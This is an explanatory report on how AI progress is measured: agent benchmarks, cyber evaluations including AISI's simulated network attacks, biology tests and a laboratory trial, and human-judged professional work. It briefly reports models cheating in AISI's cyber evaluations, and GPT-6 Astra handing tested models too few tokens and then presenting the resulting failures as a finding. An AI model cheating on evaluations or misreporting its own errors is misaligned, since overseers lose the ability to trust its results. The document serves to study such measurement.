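In τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in June 2024, an agent handles requests from a customer simulated by another language model. The agent can look up and change orders or flight bookings, and must follow a written company policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

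Companies need agents that give the right result every time, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. Pass@k, used in coding, requires only one success. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. It would have been only 2% if every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

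The next version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025 and gives the customer tools too. In its telecom tasks, the agent may have to talk a customer through changing settings on a phone. No model scored above 49% on those tasks at launch, but GPT-5 scored 96.7% two months later. That is a 30-fold rise in the odds of success, one of the fastest on any benchmark, although a jump on one narrow set of tasks is weak evidence of progress in customer service in general.

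### How errors compound and how agents recover

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never repairs them, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any failed step fails the task, it will complete 82% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. At 98% reliability per step, it would almost never have completed a task, but it completed 13.9% of them, which by the same calculation would require 99.4% reliability per step.

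Recovery changes the calculation. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes

chance of completing n steps = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

If p is still 98% but the agent repairs four out of five errors, the effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. The 50-step task then succeeds 82% of the time, as often as the 10-step task did without repairs. An agent that gets better at checking its work can improve greatly on long tasks without getting any better at individual steps. Some errors can't be repaired, however, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

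Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads an instruction may get dozens of later steps wrong, but it may make no mistakes on a task it understands. Clustering makes complete successes more common than the first formula predicts for the same average reliability per step.

Agents had plenty of room to improve at recovering from errors in mid-2026. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. At the benchmark's launch, no model in its analysis by task length completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122 genuine failures on five older benchmarks. In 36 of them, the decisive error was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

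### Why scores began low and then rose quickly

Early models often could not tell where to click. On the original OSWorld, GPT-4o completed 5.0% of tasks from screenshots and 11.4% from the accessibility tree, which gave it the position of every item. It still failed most tasks when it had those positions, so finding where to click was not its only problem.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only this skill, by asking a model to point to a named button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. The best model scored 18.9% at launch in January 2025. OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Dong and colleagues examined 122 failures and found that choosing the wrong place or control was the decisive error in only 9, while planning errors and missed feedback accounted for about three quarters. Better clicking therefore probably explains more of the early rise in scores than of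 later gains. Astra's odds of success on ScreenSpot-Pro were nearly four times Sol's, but its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was only seven points higher.

Training in simulated environments also helped. The virtual machines used for testing let a model practise a task thousands of times. *DigiRL* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on phone tasks. A small model trained only on human demonstrations completed 17.7% of them. After reinforcement learning on simulated Android phones, with another model judging success, it completed 67.2%. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, but has not published how much this contributed.

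Better harnesses raised scores even when the model stayed the same. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compared two harnesses on OSWorld, both using GPT-5 mini. One completed 54.3% of the tasks and took an average of 5 minutes per task. The other, which searches through alternative sequences of actions, completed 64.3% but averaged 19 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, letting Opus 4.7 take several actions between looks at the screen raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score barely changed.

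The step limit can reverse the ranking of two models. In Snorkel AI's results, Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, scored 4.6% with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% at all three limits, which was nearly three times Opus 4.7's score at the shortest limit and slightly below it at the longest.

### Faults in the tests

Some tasks change after researchers write them. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York, and its script looks for items at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign would make the task impossible. WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 avoid this problem by running their own copies of websites.

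Agents can also complete many tasks with little use of the screen. About 15% of OSWorld tasks require only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. A model may therefore improve on OSWorld because it has become better at coding. The same is true of OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, compared with about 37% for Opus 4.7.

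The scripts sometimes fail correct work and pass incorrect work. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. A car rental task fails agents that don't set the pick-up time to noon, which the instructions never mention. A task about zooming out of a spreadsheet accepts any lower zoom level, even one too small to read. Because some of the errors make tasks easier, the maximum score may be higher than the roughly 90% that agents could reach if every faulty task were impossible to pass. The top score on Yutori's list is 90.2%.

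Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures, including the 122 genuine ones, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken. The rate was 17.5% for OSWorld and 21.7% for WebArena, although the WebArena figure is based on only 23 failures. The share of wrong verdicts should grow as models improve, because better agents have fewer genuine failures but can't fix broken tasks. The researchers did not check recorded successes, so they could not tell whether scores were too low overall.

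The τ-bench airline tasks have shown both kinds of error. In some of them, the right response is to refuse the customer's request, which leaves the database unchanged. In 2025, researchers found that an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than GPT-4o. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight. The policy did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so the model upgraded the customer's cabin first and then changed the flight. The policy permitted both steps, but the answer key expected a refusal.

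## Cybersecurity and the life sciences

Most cybersecurity tests run models in the same kind of loop as tests of other computer tasks, and a program usually checks whether an attack worked. Since late 2024, models have improved on these tests about as fast as on software tasks, and in April 2026 the best model was well above the earlier cyber trend. Progress in biology is harder to judge. Models beat experts on some difficult written tests by 2025, but in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet.

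### From capture-the-flag to real software

Many cyber benchmarks borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests. The model must retrieve a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately flawed system, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 professional-level tasks from four such contests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of them that year. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

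The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a similar suite with four difficulty levels. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in spring 2026, as Digital Today reported.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, instead of contest puzzles. It scores each attempt out of 16 based on how much control the model gains. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training data may include information about older flaws, so scores on recently disclosed ones are more informative. On flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%. Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the training data may not explain the whole drop.

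OpenAI released the two models about two months apart, and several other cyber tests cover both. The FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench results come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI reported the rest:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9-fold |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7-fold |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8-fold |
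| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5-fold |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |

Between the same two models, the odds of success rose 2.3-fold on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and about threefold on Surge AI's specialist charts. To the extent that odds on different tests are comparable, cybersecurity therefore improved at least as much as other work. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges. Sol did slightly better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for models.

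Several companies have results on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out an operation from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% in November 2025, Mythos Preview 29.2% in April 2026 and Astra 59% in September. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, the security company that developed the test, that the different companies' results are comparable.

### Simulated company networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. A full attack takes 32 steps on *The Last Ones*, a corporate network, and seven on *Cooling Tower*, an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Scores rose as AISI allowed more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

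Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By summer, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

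Both ranges were weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both Astra models had compromised it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

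The conditions were easier than those of a real attack in several ways. The network had automated controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to navigate. These conditions do not explain why Sol failed where Astra succeeded if both models faced them.

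GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 75%. But all the runs used the same network, so they were repeated attempts at a single task. A modest gain in ability can raise success on a single task from 0% to nearly 100%, so comparing Astra with Sol cannot establish a rate of progress.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a success as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model, which came out about two months later, was nearly three times as fast. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

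### Cyber time horizons

Two organisations have adapted METR's time horizon to cybersecurity. AISI's version uses its suite of short, self-contained tasks. Just over a third of these tasks have measured expert completion times, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, which makes them much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If success on cyber tasks declines with length as gradually as on METR's software tasks, its horizon at 50% success would be about 80 minutes.

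The research firm Lyptus tested models on tasks with ten security professionals as the human comparison. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon of roughly three hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. This table lists the published doubling times, along with AISI's own calculation from METR's software data:

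| Tasks | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI | Estimate from November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber, AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Cyber, Lyptus | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Cyber, Lyptus | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Software, METR | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

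Progress in software looks slightly faster, but the difference is too small to be very meaningful. Leaving any one model out of AISI's data gives a cyber figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AI capability may still be lower in cybersecurity than in software. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, four times its horizon on Lyptus' cybersecurity tasks. That gap is two doublings, or around nine months at AISI's rate. However, Lyptus allowed only two million tokens per task, which may account for some of the gap.

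Token limits also affect the measured speed. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years are comparable, but this holds back the newest models most. In tests with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. Cyber ability has therefore probably grown faster than the 4.7-month figure suggests.

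Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the suite could barely measure them. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, avoids some of these limits by combining about fifteen benchmarks. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch takes the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from its general index, then re-estimates each model's ability using only its scores in that domain. The Cyber ECI differs because most of its benchmarks are not in the general index. They include Cybench, ExploitBench, AISI's tasks and ranges, and private tests that companies report when they release models.

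Epoch also adjusts scores where a benchmark's real maximum is below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of the 898 security flaws in the benchmark allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score, so Astra's 42.4% would count as about two thirds of the achievable score.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best model whose parameters anyone can download trails the closed frontier by about as much as Mythos Preview led the trend.

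That lead is measured against cyber's own past trend, so it does not show that cyber is improving faster than AI in general. Epoch's domain indices are also scaled in a way that rules out comparing their long-run slopes. The scores can still be compared within one model, where a Cyber ECI well above the general ECI means the model is stronger at cyber than its other results would predict. A consistent gap across new models would be evidence that cyber was improving faster than AI in general, but Epoch's published analysis of Mythos does not test for one.

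The size of the April jump is also in dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI companies, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that advanced cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected leap. A seven-month lead is large for a trend little more than a year old, but a three-month lead, the low end of Epoch's interval, would be much less remarkable.

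Most of the evidence concerns attacks on known flaws. Only one benchmark in the index focuses on defence, and Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding them, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

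According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI says the gains in cyber increasingly come as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. This fits the similar doubling times for cyber and software. The evidence so far suggests that cyber has improved about as fast as software, and therefore faster than domains such as driving. It is unclear whether cyber has outpaced software since April 2026.

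### Written tests of biology

LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about practical research skills, such as reading figures and searching databases. Each question in its ProtocolQA section describes a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and asks how to correct it. Biologists answered about 79% of these questions correctly.

OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA without answer options, so the model has to write a short answer. Scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Different people took the two versions, but removing the options probably accounts for much of the drop in scores. A claim that a model has reached expert level on ProtocolQA therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

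The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 322 questions, some with images, about problems in laboratory work. A question may have several correct options, and the model must select exactly the right set, so guessing rarely works. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

Justen (2025) compared 27 models, released from late 2022 to April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks. The top score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled over that period. This is fast progress, but biology has no widely used time horizon or equivalent of the Cyber ECI, so it is unclear whether models improved faster there than in other domains. The comparisons with experts also don't include any models released since spring 2025.

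### A randomised trial in a laboratory

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without enabling anyone to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus in the laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

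The main measure was completion of the three core tasks:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). With so few people finishing, the trial had little power to detect an effect. If 6.6% of people finish without help, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual one-sided test. This trial had fewer than a third as many.

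On measures of partial progress, participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they completed cell culture about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit is likely, and the study might have detected an effect as large as o3's lead over virologists on the written test.

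The trial measures how much mid-2025 models helped beginners and cannot show whether late-2026 models would help more. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks, so there is no series of results from which to estimate the speed of progress.

### Fast checks and slow experiments

A computer can confirm within seconds that an attack has worked, whereas cells take days to grow and a small handling error may not become visible for a week. The 153 participants had up to 24,000 hours of laboratory time between them and produced nine complete successes. A developer who wanted to train a model on such results would have very few of them, and each would be expensive to obtain.

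Laboratory work also takes manual skill that is difficult to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI rated it above any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading an explanation. But the models also made mistakes unrelated to manual skill, often giving participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials in the cloning task. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to order the right ones.

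Part of the gap between the two domains also comes from study design. AISI's ranges test a model working alone, whereas the trial tests beginners who have to ask a model the right questions and judge its answers. The results would be more comparable if beginners attacked a network with and without AI, or if a robot followed a model's instructions in a laboratory.

Safeguards can make progress look slower in both domains because many tests count a refusal as a failure. If a model's success rate on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80% while its refusal rate rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 54% to 40%. Refusal rates can change a lot in practice. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for Sol.

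AISI's Zero Energy tests and the laboratory trial avoided most of this problem by using models with safeguards disabled. Cheating, by contrast, can raise scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

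## Writing, advice and professional work judged by people or rubrics

A short story, a legal memo or advice about a sick child has no outcome that a program can check, unlike an attack on a simulated network. Judgements by people and by other models show large gains since 2024, and on one test of professional work the gains were about as fast as in coding. But the scores depend so heavily on the judging method that speeds of progress are hard to compare fairly.

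### Votes and ratings

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer alone. On Chatbot Arena, a website that academic researchers launched in 2023, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. A statistical fit turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400)).

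A gap of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds, or a 91% chance, that voters prefer the higher-rated model. A gap of 100 points means a 64% chance. Item response theory uses the same formula, but with a task's difficulty in place of the rival model's ability.

Every rating is relative to other models, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding 500 points to all the ratings wouldn't change the predictions. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at 1000 on one of its tests of office work and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on another, so scores on the two tests can't be compared. A rising record shows that voters prefer newer replies to older ones, but not how much better the newer replies are. Ten-to-one odds could reflect much better content, or a small difference that nearly every voter notices, such as tidier formatting.

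The rating gap between two models also depends on how carefully people vote. Suppose attentive voters would prefer model A to model B ten to one. If voters choose at random half the time, A wins only 70% of the votes and the gap shrinks from 400 points to about 150. Artificial Analysis now fits its ratings for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with a method that allows for such errors. The change shifted the scores but kept the models in mostly the same order. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy than rates of progress in points per year.

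Companies can also inflate their ratings by testing many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric score depends on how the grader combines the criteria. GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in total. In Artificial Analysis' version, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task.

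Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% under strict scoring, which passes a task only if every criterion is met, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*. If every task had the average of about 13 criteria and failures were independent, a model could get that score by meeting 91% of the criteria. Meeting 95% would raise the score to 52%. Strict scoring therefore makes progress look slow for a long time and then very fast.

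Expert graders are expensive, so most rubric scores now come from models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81%. These were mostly general chat questions, where the better answer is often obvious.

A model judge that usually agrees with people can still have strong biases. When Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same model for shorter or longer answers, its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%. Models also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) found that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

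Artificial Analysis tries to limit self-preference on AA-Briefcase by using a panel of three models for each verdict, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The panel can't remove biases that all three share. The rubric judges also don't see the source files a submission cites. They are told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, so a convincing invented citation could pass.

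### Creative writing

Agreement is lower on fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had ten writing experts assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and depth of character. Stories from *The New Yorker* passed about 85% of the tests, and those by the best model, an early version of Claude, passed 30%. The experts agreed moderately, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When models applied the same tests, their verdicts had no positive correlation with the experts'.

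Later AI judges did better, but on an easier task. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, where readers' votes showed which story they preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more popular story 73% of the time, and models trained on such votes reached 78%. These votes measure popularity rather than literary merit, so a good score does not mean that a model could replace the experts in the earlier study.

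The gap in quality itself may depend a lot on training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the passages by trained human writers. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, the experts preferred the AI's passages. This suggests that ordinary chatbots wrote worse than the underlying technology allowed. However, the passages were at most 450 words long and imitated existing authors, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could write a good novel.

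Reasoning models also produced more ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model variants on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was too similar to the others or made too little sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and 31 to 35 with it, a useful comparison because the base model was the same. But an idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 from the judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, so the count measures variety much more than quality.

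These studies show that AI writing improved, but not how fast, because none of them repeats the same human judgements on models from several years.

### Health advice and diagnosis

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is one of the largest rubric tests of advice. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and

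score = points earned / maximum possible points.

Suppose a rubric for replies to someone with chest pain gives 8 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language, but deducts 6 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that does the first two things and also recommends the drug scores 7 out of 15, or 47%. An average score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of replies were safe.

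Scores roughly doubled from 32% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 60% for o3 and 67% for GPT-5 (August 2025). When OpenAI asked physicians to improve models' replies, the physicians raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models but not of those from April 2025 models. By this measure, models had caught up with the physicians editing their replies, although physicians don't normally write long chat replies, and the rubric rewards completeness.

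Longer replies have more chances to earn points. Artificial Analysis now adjusts for length on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones. All of these scores measure how well a reply matches what physicians think it should contain, not whether patients who follow the advice get better.

A diagnosis is easier to check because the published case includes the answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before committing to a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more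 typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The hard cases cover many specialties, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the smaller gap on emergency cases is a fairer guide to everyday medicine. The study also shows how well AI performs, not how quickly it has improved. In a 2025 preprint on 304 of the journal's cases, Microsoft had already reported 80% to 86% diagnostic accuracy for MAI-DxO, depending on how much the system spent on tests.

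### Professional work compared with a person's

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) avoids the main weakness of Elo ratings by comparing every model with the same human work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a nurse's care plan or an engineer's design. OpenAI published 220 of them. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

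| Model | Released | Better than or equal to the professional's | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.4% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 4.9 |

The odds rose about 34-fold in 22 months, or sevenfold a year. That is slightly faster than Kaliaperumal's 5.8-fold estimate for SWE-bench Verified, as far as odds on different tests can be compared. It is direct evidence that progress is not always slow where no program can check the work.

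However, GDPval's tasks suit models well because each is self-contained, includes the necessary files and requires no discussion with a client. Human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of judgements, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them on 66%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were common.

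APEX-Agents, another test of professional work, shows a similar rise. It gives agents multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and grades the results with rubrics. The best model scored 24% when Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, launched the benchmark in January 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a margin of 4.7 points. The odds of success rose nearly tenfold within a year, although Mercor revised the benchmark in between.

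### Freelance projects, GDPx and Epoch's own work

Scores are much lower when the work must be good enough for a client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). These results date from October 2025, within weeks of GDPval's first results, in which Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals almost half the time. The two benchmarks tested models of the same generation, so the difference comes mainly from the kind of work and the standard it had to meet.

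SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched the GDPx benchmark in November 2026 with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. It worked with 14 specialist data suppliers and chose fields where it expects powerful models to be most valuable, leaving out government, real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where answers get either full credit or none by default.

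Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by November 26. With 206 tasks, the margin of error on such scores is about five points either way. Refusals in cybersecurity, biology and alignment also lower some models' scores. The designers looked for tasks that current models usually fail, so low scores at launch were almost guaranteed. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, which also covers finance and law, so neither benchmark's scores should be treated as a measure of AI's overall ability in those professions.

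Epoch AI judged AI models by the standards it uses for its own staff. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his regular tasks to models, which failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends repeating this exercise to track progress. The larger October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each of six models got one attempt per task, with a workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new hire (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

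*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met the most rubric items, at 65%, but that all of the work would still have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's simpler style.

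Epoch removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but it hides progress, because a task that models master no longer counts towards their score. Again, no model met the employee standard in the next round, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 17. The rounds have so few tasks that even a model that fails all 11 in a round like October's could have a true success rate as high as 24%.

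### Slower progress or weaker measurement

There is better evidence that models perform worse on work judged by people or rubrics than that they improve more slowly on it. In Epoch's October test, leading models did better on coding and data analysis than on designing experiments and interpreting results. The comparison is fairly convincing because the same organisation set the standard for both kinds of work. But it covers only one moment, and scores rose quickly on GDPval and APEX-Agents, which have records over a longer period.

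Poor measurement can make progress look slower, as well as adding uncertainty. If a model's share of acceptable work rises from 50% to 90%, its odds of producing acceptable work rise ninefold. But if judges give the wrong verdict 20% of the time, the measured share rises only from 50% to 74%, and the measured odds rise less than threefold. A programming test with reliable checks would show the full gain.

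Human judgements can show clear progress when they have a fixed reference point. Epoch AI reports that US adults recognised roughly 71% of images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated, but that the figure fell to 54% for Midjourney models from 2025 onwards. Guessing would give 50%, so people have lost most of their ability to tell. This measures realism rather than artistic quality.

For writing and professional work, researchers could mix outputs from 2024, 2025 and 2026 models with human work and have the same experts grade them blind in one session. That would stop rising expectations from affecting the results. They could then add more judges per item to make the verdicts more reliable. If the measured gains grew as a result, poor measurement would explain at least part of the apparent lag. If the gains stayed small even with reliable verdicts, progress really would be slower.

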